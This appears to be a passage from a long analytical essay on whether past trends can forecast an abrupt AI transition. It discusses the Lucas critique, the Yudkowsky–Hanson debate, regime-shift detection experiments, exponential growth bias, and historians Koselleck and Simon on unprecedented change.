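Yudkowsky recounts that something like this happened in the United States. Economists had observed the Phillips curve while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped trying to moderate inflation so that it could push unemployment lower, employers and employees adjusted their expectations and the curve shifted. By the time Lucas wrote, the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

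The old data could be accurate and still mislead policymakers, because they described how people behaved under a policy that was about to change. Lucas proposed identifying the factors underlying the curve that a change of policy would not alter, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources. Economists could then work out how people with those preferences would respond to the new policy.

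The Lucas critique applies to some regularities more than others, unlike Hume's problem, which applies to all of them equally. Anyone who uses the critique has to identify what produced the regularity and give a reason to think this will change. Even then, the critique shows only that the regularity may fail. Some regularities survive large changes in their surroundings because they never depended on what changed, and economists can be wrong about which features are stable.

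### Moore's law with faster researchers

Yudkowsky applies the critique to computer chips. He once asked Kurzweil about a graph that extended a historical trend until a $1,000 computer was as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. He wanted to know why the trend would not change once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the reply was impromptu. Kurzweil's answer would be correct if chips became harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why the two rates should match.

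He then extends the same record differently. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while human researchers think at a constant speed, and then the researchers themselves start running on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in 9 calendar months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and the total approaches a limit:

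18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

Ten doublings would take just under three years instead of 15, and computers would become infinitely fast at the end of the 36th month. This growth follows a hyperbola, like the curve fitted to the tonnage of the Royal Navy's warships, which implied infinite tonnage in about 1869.

Yudkowsky treats the calculation as a hint, not a forecast. He calls it just as naive as Kurzweil's steady line, and he expects physical limits to stop the growth well before infinity. The result also depends on every part of the research speeding up. If researchers spend only half of the first 18-month doubling thinking, and the other half waiting for factories and tests that do not speed up, the doublings take 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, but never less than 9. Progress then becomes at most twice as fast.

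In both versions, chips would improve faster than before, and this is the part Yudkowsky defends, using an extreme case. Researchers who thought a million times as fast as humans would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it hard to believe that they would still need 18 months for each new generation of chips. The old pace would continue only if chips became much harder to build just as AI systems began to design them. He considers that coincidence possible but unsupported.

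The history of chips also gives some reason to doubt that faster researchers would shorten the doubling time. Engineers have long needed computers to design processors with billions of transistors, so faster chips have already sped up part of the work without obviously shortening the doubling time. Yudkowsky himself reports that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors. Both facts suggest that chips were becoming harder to improve and that growing effort kept the pace steady. If so, faster researchers would have to overcome the rising difficulty before progress could speed up.

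The speed at which a processor performs one operation after another followed its own version of Moore's law until 2004, when the pattern broke down without any change in who did the research. The number of transistors in a given area was still on trend when Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. Knowing that engineers' efforts drove both trends would not have been enough to predict which would fail.

### Hanson's warning about untested ideas

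Yudkowsky's reasoning uses quantities that nobody has measured, such as how hard it is to improve a chip and how much its designers know. In the 2008 debate, Hanson objected to reasoning this way about distant events because he thought it "way too easy" to invent new theories and mechanisms. He concluded that "far is just the wrong place to try new things" and wanted people to show that new concepts work on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. He thought that someone who explains the huge voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, for example, should first look for that matter nearby or try to create it.

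He accepted that a new event could differ from an old one in some ways. He pointed out that the useful description of a thing depends on the purpose, as when a person judges a hammer by its weight to pack a tool kit but by its color to decorate a wall. For machine minds, he preferred concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He used them to compare an AI transition with earlier accelerations of growth.

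Yudkowsky replied that a concept can pass such tests without the data supporting it. His example was a theory of economic growth in which people create new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. With 100 existing ideas, there are 161,700 possible combinations, far more than anyone can explore. But the theory uses only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to pursue them. Any theory with that conclusion would fit the record equally well, so the record does not show that new ideas come from combinations of three.

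He also asked Hanson how someone could have anticipated the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough to do "a decent job." If an AI transition is as different from earlier events as the arrival of humans was, a forecaster who follows Hanson's advice may have no good concepts to use.

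The warning still applies to precise forecasts based on untested quantities. It applies less to the Lucas critique, which held up in an ordinary economic case before anyone applied it to AI. Yudkowsky accepts part of the objection, admitting that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that he can offer only vague, qualitative predictions. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson again calls the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions about AI risk. He recommends collecting examples, checking which abstract claims hold in them, and comparing the results for related concepts.

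### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can predict the future course of history, at least insofar as it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state a discovery in full today would already have made it.

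The argument seems especially relevant to AI, since an AI transition would depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, some of which machines might make. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, could predict its own future results. If the argument works, it counts against confident predictions of gradual progress as much as against confident predictions of abrupt change, because both kinds of change depend on future discoveries.

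But people can sometimes predict that a discovery will come, or how fast a field will advance, without knowing what the discovery will be. Dryden expected long-range missiles in 1945, although nobody yet knew how to build one that could cross an ocean. Moore's law gave good forecasts of chips for decades, although the engineers who relied on it did not know which inventions would sustain it. Popper's argument is strongest against predictions of what people or machines will learn, and much weaker against predictions of pace.

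Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Yudkowsky's claim that chips would improve faster if researchers ran on computers has this form. It leaves open when researchers will run on computers and what they will invent.

### Facts that license a forecast

Norton's reply to the general doubt about induction also helps with the specific doubt about AI. He compares two inferences. In one, some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. In the other, some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. The inferences have the same form, but chemists trust only the first. The difference is in the materials. Samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

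Norton concludes that facts about the subject, rather than any universal rule, justify an inference from past cases. Because those facts hold only within a limited domain, he says that "all induction is local." For instance, Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and described the shape of its crystals in general. Her sample was also entirely in Paris, but she did not conclude that all radium chloride was there. Chemists had already established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, which justified generalizing about shape but not about location. Even that justification was imperfect, since some substances form more than one type of crystal.

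On this account, someone who doubts a forecast can investigate the fact that supports it instead of arguing about whether the future resembles the past. Norton thinks this also avoids Hume's circle, because ordinary scientific inferences support these background facts, other facts support those inferences, and so on. He leaves open where such chains end and whether their endings cause problems. Other philosophers have looked for cases where people seem to reason well from experience without any such background facts. According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, Thomas Kelly identified such cases as the natural place to challenge the theory, and Richard Dawid developed the challenge in detail.

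Even if Norton has not solved Hume's problem, his account clarifies what a forecast about AI requires. Extending Moore's law from one decade to the next is justified partly because human engineers, thinking at human speed, do much of the work. If AI systems took over that work, we would lose this reason to expect the trend to continue, but that alone would not show that progress must speed up. Someone who still expects gradual change could point to facts that AI research would leave in place, such as the time it takes to build a factory. The dispute would then be about which facts matter most, and people can investigate that.

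A trend can break even when some of what underlies it stays the same. Russell's example was the rule that unsupported bodies fall. Balloons and airplanes are exceptions, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain why they rise as well as why most things fall. Someone who knew those laws could therefore have understood a flying machine before seeing one.

The first nuclear reactor shows how useful it can be to know what causes a pattern. On December 2, 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Anyone who only watched the instruments would have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until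 the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

The neutrons had followed the same physics throughout. Fermi could predict the break because he knew that physics well enough to calculate, before the team finished building the pile, how many layers of uranium it would need. Yudkowsky, who tells this story, wrote in 2013 that nobody understood nearly as well how hard it would be for an AI to improve its own thinking. He hoped only to learn whether such improvement would level off or keep climbing, and did not expect anyone to calculate when it would start.

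## How well people notice that a pattern has broken

Fermi knew in advance when the neutron count would stop leveling off. People who cannot calculate a break have to infer it from what they observe. They can underreact, by mistaking a break for an unusual result of the old pattern, or overreact, by mistaking an unusual result for a break. Premise 2 of the argument, that people judge badly when a pattern breaks, covers only the cases where something has changed.

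Businesses have both missed real changes and reacted to changes that never came. In the late 1970s, managers at the American bicycle maker Schwinn thought the mountain bike was a fad and were slow to sell one. The company lost its dominance of the American market, which contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving into a manufacturing method based on X-rays, concluded that the technology was changing fundamentally, and shifted significant resources in response, but the change did not come. Massey and Wu (2005) give these examples in *Detecting Regime Shifts* but warn against reading much into them. They instead ran experiments in which they knew exactly whether and when a pattern had broken.

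### The task and the correct answer

A computer draws balls one at a time from a red urn, which holds mostly red balls. Before each draw, including the first, it may switch permanently to a blue urn, which holds mostly blue balls. Participants see only the balls, and after each one they state the probability that the computer has switched.

The correct answer depends on the balls drawn and on two numbers that stay on the screen throughout. The first, the switch probability, is the chance that the computer changes urns before any given draw. The second, the reliability of the signals, is how many times more often the blue urn produces a blue ball than the red urn does. It is 9 to 1 if the blue urn is 90 percent blue and the red urn is 10 percent blue, and 1.5 to 1 if they are 60 and 40 percent blue.

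Suppose the switch probability is 10 percent and the reliability is 9 to 1. In 100 runs with these settings, the computer would switch before the first draw in about 10, and about 9 of those would produce a blue ball. It would not switch in the other 90, but about 9 of those would produce a blue ball too. Half of these 18 blue balls come from the blue urn, so if the first ball is blue, the participant should put the probability of a switch at 50 percent.

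Now suppose the switch probability is 1 percent and the reliability only 1.5 to 1. In 1,000 runs, the computer would switch to the blue urn in 10, and 6 of those would produce a blue ball. Of the 990 runs without a switch, 396 would also produce a blue ball. Only 6 of the 402 blue balls would come from the blue urn, so drawing a blue ball should raise the probability of a switch from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent.

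Both answers follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of a switch after a blue ball = odds before the ball × reliability

With a 10 percent switch probability, the odds that a switch has happened are 10 to 90, or 1/9, before the ball is drawn, and multiplying by a reliability of 9 makes them even. With a 1 percent switch probability, the odds start at 1/99, and multiplying by a reliability of 1.5 gives 1/66. Drawing a red ball divides the odds by the reliability instead. The odds also rise slightly before each new draw, because a switch could happen then.

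The gap widens if the next ball is also blue. The correct answer becomes 92 percent where switches are common and signals clear, but stays below 4 percent where switches are rare and signals noisy. In that stable, noisy setting, a participant would have to see nine blue balls in a row before a switch became more likely than not.

### Three experiments

Massey and Wu expected people to react mainly to the latest balls, and too little to how reliable those signals are and how often change occurs. They call this system neglect. Someone who reacts to every blue ball in much the same way will underreact when switches are common and signals are clear, and overreact when switches are rare and signals are noisy.

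The idea came from earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on how people weigh evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70 percent of the time, and someone has to work out which side. People find 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60. The longer series is slightly better evidence, because its strength depends on the excess of heads over tails, which is four in the longer series and three in the shorter one. People focus on the proportion of heads and give too little weight to the number of tosses.

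In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 runs of ten balls. The switch probability ranged from 2 to 20 percent and the reliability from 1.5 to 1 up to 9 to 1. Massey and Wu paid them more for more accurate estimates. After a blue ball, the typical participant raised their estimate of the probability of a switch by about 8 percentage points, when the correct increase was about 16. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of switch probability and reliability.

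On its own, this result supports premise 2. Participants' revisions fell furthest short where switches were most common and signals clearest, as system neglect predicts. There, they raised their estimates by about 12 points instead of 23. Where switches were rarest and signals least clear, they raised them by about 2 points instead of 6. But these figures do not establish system neglect, because someone who made only half of every correct revision would also fall furthest short where the largest revision was due.

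Massey and Wu estimated the switch probabilities and reliabilities that best explained participants' answers. Participants behaved as if a 2 percent switch probability were about 3.4 percent and a 20 percent one were about 10 percent. They treated a reliability of 1.5 to 1 as roughly 2 to 1, and 9 to 1 as roughly 5.5 to 1. Uniform caution would not produce this pattern, because it would not make people overestimate the small values.

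The second experiment dealt with careless error. When the correct answer is close to 100 percent, almost any slip will be too low, so random mistakes can look like underreaction. Massey and Wu gave 32 undergraduates sequences chosen so that the correct final answer was always close to 40, 50 or 60 percent. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 41 percent when switches are rare and signals noisy, as does the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red when switches are common and signals clear.

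Participants tended to give answers that were too high when the balls looked like evidence of a switch but the system was stable and noisy, and too low when the balls looked unremarkable but the system made a switch likely. Of the 32 participants, 29 showed this pattern in most comparisons. Random error is unlikely to explain it, because random error should affect matched sequences like these equally.

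In their third experiment, Massey and Wu asked 50 students to predict the color of the next ball instead of stating a probability. The students were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for someone using Bayes' rule. They also changed their predictions 42 percent more often than Bayes' rule required, so in this experiment they tended to overreact overall.

Massey and Wu suggest that the form of the question may explain the difference. People who state probabilities can start from their previous figure and adjust it too little, while people who predict a color must either keep their prediction or reverse it. If the form of the question does explain the difference, no experiment of this kind can settle whether people underreact in general. But all three experiments show that people distinguish too little between situations that call for large reactions and those that call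 for small ones.

The students first predicted a blue ball when the correct probability of a switch averaged 90 percent in the most volatile setting with the clearest signals, but only 11 percent in the most stable and noisy setting. Part of this gap comes from the settings themselves, although a perfect predictor would never choose blue at 11 percent. With a 20 percent switch probability and 9 to 1 reliability, a single blue ball at the start makes a switch 69 percent likely, so even a perfect predictor would usually change at well above 50 percent.

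Premise 2 therefore covers only half of the finding. People are slow to accept some breaks, and they also see breaks that have not happened. Someone who has lived through many years of gradual change might dismiss clear signs of an abrupt change, or might mistake a run of striking news for a turning point.

### Whether practice helps

The participants in 2005 faced new numbers in every run, so they had little chance to learn how any one system behaved. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 runs each, with the same switch probability and reliability throughout. After each run, they told the students whether and when the computer had switched.

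Practice helped only modestly. When the researchers compared pairs of settings, underreaction increased as switches became more common or signals clearer in 43 of 48 comparisons over the whole experiment, and still in 40 of 48 over the last four runs. Only 55 percent of the students moved closer to the earnings of an ideal player as they went on, not clearly different from chance. Most of the improvement came in settings with the clearest signals.

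Li and colleagues trace the difference to how consistent the feedback was. They worked out, in hindsight, the best way to react to the balls in one run, then applied that strategy to other runs in the same setting. With 9 to 1 reliability and a 2 percent switch probability, one such strategy also worked on the other runs, earning between 48 and 80 cents. With 3 to 1 reliability and a 10 percent switch probability, another strategy gained 77 cents on one run and lost 64 on another, so a student who learned from one run might do worse on the next.

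Feedback in the experiment was prompt and unambiguous, but Li and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is likely to be late and hard to interpret. Someone judging whether an AI transition has begun would also have no earlier runs of the same event to practice on.

### Whether people pull every estimate toward the average

Wang, Wu and Wu's brain-imaging study in eLife, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, used nearly the same numbers as the worked example above. Thirty people did the ball task in a scanner, and another 60 did two control tasks. On average, participants treated a 1 percent switch probability as about 3.7 percent and a 10 percent one as about 6.5 percent. They treated a reliability of 1.5 to 1 as about 2 to 1, and 9 to 1 as about 3.5 to 1.

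If we put these averages into Bayes' rule, the participant's answer after one blue ball would be about 7 percent where the correct answer is 1.5 percent, and about 20 percent where it is 50 percent. The distorted answers differ by a factor of about three, while the correct ones differ by a factor of more than 30.

The scans linked the two numbers to different parts of the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline in the lower front of the brain, varied with how strongly people believed that a switch had happened, while activity in a network that includes areas farther back varied with the strength of the evidence. People's behavior also suggested two separate weaknesses, since those who distorted the switch probability more did not tend to distort the reliability more. These results help locate the judgments in the brain but don't explain why people make the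 mistakes.

A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper suggested that participants may have pulled every switch probability toward the experiment's average of about 5 percent. This would explain why they treated probabilities of 1, 5 and 10 percent as roughly 3.7, 5.2 and 6.5 percent, without assuming that they focused on the balls at the expense of the system. The reviewer also suggested that some participants might have ignored the numbers or avoided stating very high or low probabilities.

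Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had already addressed attraction to the average, partly by using sequences with matched answers. This counts against the idea that people merely shift their final answers toward the middle, because the correct final answers were the same in every setting. It does not rule out the reviewer's main suggestion, that people shift the switch probability and the reliability toward the middle before combining them with what they have seen.

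The practice experiment provides a better test, although its designers had another purpose. Each student saw only one switch probability and one reliability, so the experiment gave them no other values to average these with. The students still showed system neglect, though somewhat less than participants in the 2005 study. Averaging across the values in an experiment may therefore contribute to the effect but cannot fully explain it. The students' prior ideas about a normal rate of change could still have influenced them.

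If people outside the laboratory pull their estimates toward the rate of change they are used to, those who have known mostly gradual change will expect change to stay gradual, much as premise 1 implies. None of these experiments measured what rate of change the participants were used to.

### Curves that accelerate

In the ball task, the source changes at a definite moment, but change can also surprise people when the process behind it stays the same. Something that grows by a steady percentage adds more each day than the day before, and people tend to underestimate how large it will become. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

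Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities in late March 2020, when the country had closed its schools and most of its shops. One group learned that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26 percent a day, and estimated without a calculator how many it would have after 30 days. The correct answer is 974 × 1.26³⁰, or about a million. The median answer was 15,000, and 90 percent of the group answered too low.

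A straight-line projection, which adds the first day's increase of about 253 cases every day, gives roughly 8,600 cases. The median student allowed for some acceleration but gave an estimate much closer to the straight line than to the curve.

Other groups did better with the same curve. When Schonger and Sele described the growth as doubling every three days, the median answer rose to 256,000. When they asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct one, 30 days. Much of the error therefore depends on the framing of the question. Someone who badly underestimates how large something will be in a month may still judge fairly well when it will reach a given size.

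Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found it in highly educated people who were aware of the phenomenon. Earlier attempts to correct it by teaching had mixed results.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, had more success correcting Americans' misperceptions of growth in March 2020. They asked participants how many coronavirus cases the United States had recorded on each of the previous five days. Participants put the numbers too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. In a second study, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected the error.

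In a third study, every participant knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the total 15 days later. Some had to make the estimate in five three-day steps, and their final figures were 173 percent higher than those of participants who answered in one step. Lammers and colleagues suggest that constant news about a personal threat may have made people readier to learn than in earlier experiments. The same correction might therefore work less well for a topic that worries people less.

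These results are relevant to an AI transition in which growth speeds up without any single jump. People could project such growth far too low, so intuitions formed during slow growth could mislead them even without the possible break described in Premise 3. However, the experiments used growth at a constant percentage rate and did not test how people project a rate that is itself rising.

The question in the Swiss experiment also said that cases grew by 26 percent a day, which fixed the correct answer. Real epidemics eventually slow down, so someone who miscalculates exponential growth and projects too few cases may still turn out to be right.

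### When nobody knows the odds of a break

Participants in the ball task knew the switch probability and the reliability of the signals, but nobody knows either number for a historical break. This limits what the experiments can show about premise 2, though some evidence comes from settings where people do not have these numbers.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, began with a simpler task in which the source never switched. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 60 percent of the time, treating the weakest as twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time.

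The researchers then looked for the same pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders in these markets have money at stake, and nobody tells them how informative the latest news is. Prices show the market's probability for each outcome, but not the correct probability.

The researchers got around this problem by using a property of Bayes' rule. Someone who revises beliefs correctly changes them only when they learn something, so on average the movement in their beliefs must equal the fall in their uncertainty. The researchers measured movement by adding up the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty by multiplying the probability that an outcome will happen by the probability that it won't.

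A team with a 50 percent chance of winning starts with an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which falls to zero when the game ends. If the market's estimate went straight from 50 to 100 percent, the movement would also be 0.25. If the estimate first went from 50 to 60 and back twice, those four changes would add 0.04 to the movement but leave the estimate where it started. Movement can exceed the initial uncertainty by chance in a single game, but an average excess over thousands of games is a sign of overreaction.

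Augenblick and colleagues examined more than 20,000 sporting events and over four million daily option prices. Long before an outcome was known, when each piece of news was only weakly informative, prices moved too much. Close to the end, when news was more informative, they tended to move too little. For options, the shift occurred about two weeks before the contract expired. This test is less direct than a laboratory experiment because the researchers used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices also reflect traders' willingness to bear risk. But it suggests that the pattern does not depend on people stating probabilities or on the rewards being small.

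People may also have trouble estimating how noisy their surroundings are. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning asked 70 participants to choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought gains and losses. The amounts varied partly at random and partly because the underlying values drifted, and the researchers did not say how much of each to expect. Participants correctly gave recent results more weight when the values drifted quickly, but they did not consistently give noisier results less weight, as they should have. The researchers' modeling suggests that participants had only a rough idea of the noise and mistook some of it for real change.

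Other evidence is more favorable. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) describes two large experiments in which people told random variation from real change by observation alone, and sped up or slowed their learning as appropriate for each.

Even so, the participants in these studies learned from long series of outcomes, which an AI transition would not provide. An observer's initial estimate of the switch probability could therefore matter more than any error in reading the signals. Suppose one observer puts the chance of an abrupt AI transition starting this year at about 0.1 percent, AI Impacts' annual rate for large, clear jumps, and another puts it at 10 percent. Both then see a sign that is nine times as likely if the transition is starting as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the first observer should raise the probability to only about 0.9 percent,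 and the second should raise it to 50 percent.

The reliability of any such sign is equally uncertain. Estimating it for a striking new AI system would require knowing how much more often such systems appear at the start of an abrupt transition than during gradual progress. Without both numbers, researchers cannot say whether people who dismiss the new system are underreacting or people who are alarmed by it are overreacting.

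Massey and Wu accept that decision makers usually lack these numbers, and advise them to try harder to find out how stable their environment is and how informative its signals are. For an AI transition, this would mean studying how often comparable changes have happened and what warning signs came before them, which is possible only if some past changes are comparable.

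## Whether history can describe something without precedent

Comparing an AI transition with past changes assumes that the past contains something like it. For most of European history, educated people took comparisons with the past for granted. The Roman orator Cicero called history *magistra vitae*, the teacher of life, and writers repeated the phrase into the eighteenth century. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck's *Historia Magistra Vitae* (2004) describes how the idea lost influence.

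### History as life's teacher

Koselleck begins with an incident from 1811, when a Prussian finance official named Oelssen wanted to pay the state's debts by printing paper money. Friedrich von Raumer, an aide to the statesman Hardenberg, had run out of arguments against the plan, so he asked whether Oelssen remembered what the Greek historian Thucydides had written about the harm done by too much paper money in Athens. Oelssen agreed that this was important experience and gave way. Raumer knew that Athens had no paper money, but he had guessed that Oelssen would accept an invented precedent to avoid looking ignorant.

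A German encyclopedia of 1735 explained that when we cannot experience something ourselves, we have to follow the experience of others. Koselleck points out that this works only while conditions stay fundamentally the same. Until the eighteenth century they mostly did, or they changed so slowly that old examples remained useful.

He finds evidence of the change in the German language. In the mid-eighteenth century, *die Geschichte* was usually a plural, meaning a stock of separate histories that readers could search for useful examples. Over the following decades it became a singular, meaning history as a whole. History in this sense is a single process that happens only once, so it cannot contain a match for the present case.

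The French Revolution made the difficulty obvious. In 1797 the writer Chateaubriand, living in exile, tried to predict its course by comparing it with earlier revolutions, but found that by nightfall events had overtaken what he had written during the day. About a century later, the American historian Henry Adams collected signs that population, production and the speed of machines were growing faster and faster. He concluded that a teacher could no longer hope to teach people how to behave, and could at most teach them to react.

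### Experience and expectation

In another essay, Koselleck describes the same change using two concepts, the "space of experience" and the "horizon of expectation." Experience is the past that people carry with them now, including their memories, habits they are no longer aware of, and what earlier generations and institutions have passed on to them. Expectation is the future as people imagine it now, through hopes, fears, plans and calculations.

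Koselleck calls experience a space because it holds many periods at once, in no particular order, like clothes tumbling behind the glass of a washing machine. He says expectation has a horizon because nobody can see beyond a certain line, and that line moves. He illustrates this with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already visible on the horizon. A listener looks up "horizon" and finds it defined as an apparent line that retreats as one approaches it.

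Koselleck thinks it is a mistake either to base all one's expectations on experience or to ignore experience. A forecast gets its probability from what has already happened, but the forecaster also has to consider possibilities that have never happened. The French minister Turgot, for example, urged Louis XVI to make reforms to avoid the fate of Charles I of England, who had been executed by his opponents more than a century earlier. The precedent was a good one, but Louis was executed despite the warning.

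According to Koselleck, the gap between experience and expectation has widened in modern times. Two hundred years ago, peasants made up as much as 80 percent of the population in many parts of Europe. They expected roughly the life their parents had lived, and new tools spread too slowly to change that expectation. Many Christians expected the world to end, but they could hold that belief alongside their everyday expectations, and when one prophecy failed they thought the next more likely to come true. In the late eighteenth century, people increasingly expected life on earth to become different and better. Science and industry kept the gap open, because past inventions made people confident that more would come, but people could not predict from them what the new ones would be.

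For more than two centuries, many Europeans have expected the future to differ from the past. This complicates premise 1 of the argument about AI, that people learn what to expect by noticing what stays the same. These Europeans were still basing their expectations on a pattern in the past, but the pattern was one of change.

People have long felt that events had left the past behind. Koselleck quotes a writer in 1799 who said that the French Revolution seemed to mock all historical wisdom, and another in 1884 who thought a century now brought nearly as much progress as a thousand years once had. Neither was obviously wrong, since both lived through enormous changes. But people have felt this way about several different events, so the feeling alone is weak evidence that AI has no precedent.

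### A new subject instead of a new stage

The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that people now expect a different kind of novelty. *History Begins in the Future* (Simon, 2018) starts from the claim that ideas of history, change and the future depend on one another. To say that something has a history is to say that it changes over time, and it can go on changing only if its future can differ from its past. Simon's test case is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued that nobody could improve on liberal democracy as an ideal. He concluded that large-scale historical change was over, and called this "the end of history." If the three ideas do depend on one another, people who come to imagine a new kind of future will also need new ideas of change and history.

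The older package dates from the Enlightenment, and in it history is the development of a single subject, such as humanity, reason or freedom, which passes through stages but remains recognizably the same. Simon thinks the campaign for women's suffrage makes sense as a story of this kind. The newer package has spread since the Second World War, along with the prospects of nuclear war, drastic climate change and machines more intelligent than people.

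| | Older package | Newer package |
|---|---|---|
| Future | The fulfillment of something already under way | The arrival of a new subject that did not develop from an earlier one |
| Change | Stages in the life of one subject | One subject replacing another |
| History | The development of that subject | A series of replacements |

Simon (2017), in *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, calls the creation of a superintelligence the "most illustrative example" of unprecedented change. Better schools might produce wiser people, but a machine that could outthink everyone would not be a later stage in the life of humanity. In the interview *Runaway futures, technology and the collapse of understanding*, Simon and Narita (2020) discuss transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Some present this as a continuation of the Enlightenment. Simon disagrees, because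 Enlightenment thinkers wanted to perfect human beings, whereas transhumanists imagine something other than human taking their place.

Simon thinks that no broader story of development could connect human history with a future that belongs to a different subject. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI would be a change of kind, because a broader measure can still cover a change of kind. For example, the time a message takes to cross the Atlantic can be measured for both ships and the telegraph.

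He does not predict that any of this will happen, and in his 2019 book, *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he writes that whether these prospects come true does not matter to his argument. He uses "unprecedented" to describe how people perceive a change, not the change itself. His theory therefore cannot support premise 3, that an AI transition may be a break. At most it explains why many people expect one, but his evidence for that expectation comes from films such as *Ex Machina*, laboratory demonstrations and public debates, which show that the idea is familiar but not how many people believe it.

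The idea of a subject without a past also has a problem. Simon defines unprecedented change as the arrival of a subject with "no past condition from which it could unfold." This may be reasonable if he means that a machine mind would not be a newer version of anything older. But such a mind would still have causes, including chips, earlier programs, the work of engineers and the human writing used to train it. Fermi could use physics to predict how the first reactor would behave. If something similar is possible for AI, even partly, a forecaster could learn from the past without finding an earlier case that resembles AI.

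### Whether precedents make people complacent

Simon also objects that historians who look for precedents "domesticate" the new by presenting it as the latest form of something old. When people worry about robots, for instance, historians point to the mechanical figures of the Middle Ages or antiquity. Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins a history of transhumanism by saying that the desire for new capacities is as old as our species.

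Simon's fullest example is the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity has altered the Earth as a whole. Different scholars have traced its beginning to the steam engine 250 years ago, to farming several thousand years ago, and to early hunters eleven thousand years ago. Simon thinks it would hardly have helped delegates at the 2015 United Nations climate conference to hear that they had been living in the Anthropocene for eleven thousand years. He argues that the further back historians trace a danger, the more ordinary and less urgent it seems.

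That may be true of some histories, but Simon does not test whether reading them makes people less willing to act. Precedents can also alarm people. Turgot cited the execution of Charles I to argue for reform, and Raumer invented a precedent to stop a policy he thought dangerous. Scientists at Mount St. Helens might have given a stronger warning if they had fully understood the precedent at Bezymianny. A precedent reassures people mainly when the earlier change was slow or turned out well.

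A comparison that reduces urgency may still be accurate. If AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, people who expect a sudden upheaval should feel less urgency. Simon considers a version of this objection when he asks whether we should welcome historians who calm excited talk about technology and extinction. He answers that historians who merely counter public concerns will lose their public importance, and that criticizing a new concern before trying to understand it may do more harm than good. The first answer is about historians' standing and does not show that their comparisons are wrong. The second is more persuasive, but trying to understand a new concern could include checking whether it has precedents.

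### The past as a series of breaks

Simon wants to keep using history. He recognizes that people cannot make sense of something completely unlike everything they know, so he proposes seeing the past itself as a series of unprecedented changes, in which new subjects replaced earlier ones instead of developing from them. The next change would still be unfamiliar in content, but people would be familiar with changes of that type.

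One of Simon's examples is a book by the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that human rights as we know them date from the 1970s. Moyn denies that they grew out of Greek philosophy, Christianity or the Enlightenment, although each contains ideas that look similar. On Simon's account, people can learn from this kind of history only who they no longer are, since it does not explain who they are by tracing their origins.

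This gives people a way to talk about unprecedented change, but little guidance about it. Simon doesn't say how often such changes occur, what signs come before them, or how people have coped with them, and his definition makes these questions hard to answer. If each change were entirely unlike the ones before, studying the last one would reveal nothing about the next. Forecasters could use features that the changes had in common, such as a typical pace or early warning signs, but then the next change would not be completely without precedent.

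A record of real breaks would still support the modest conclusion that nobody can rule out a break by saying that breaks never happen. But Simon describes the series as something we "postulate" to make sense of the future we expect, so it can't be independent evidence for that future. Moyn's example also differs greatly from AI, since the people who adopted human rights were as human as those who had lived without them. The arrival of human beings, which Yudkowsky raised in his debate with Hanson, is a much closer comparison, but one case is little evidence of how often such breaks happen.

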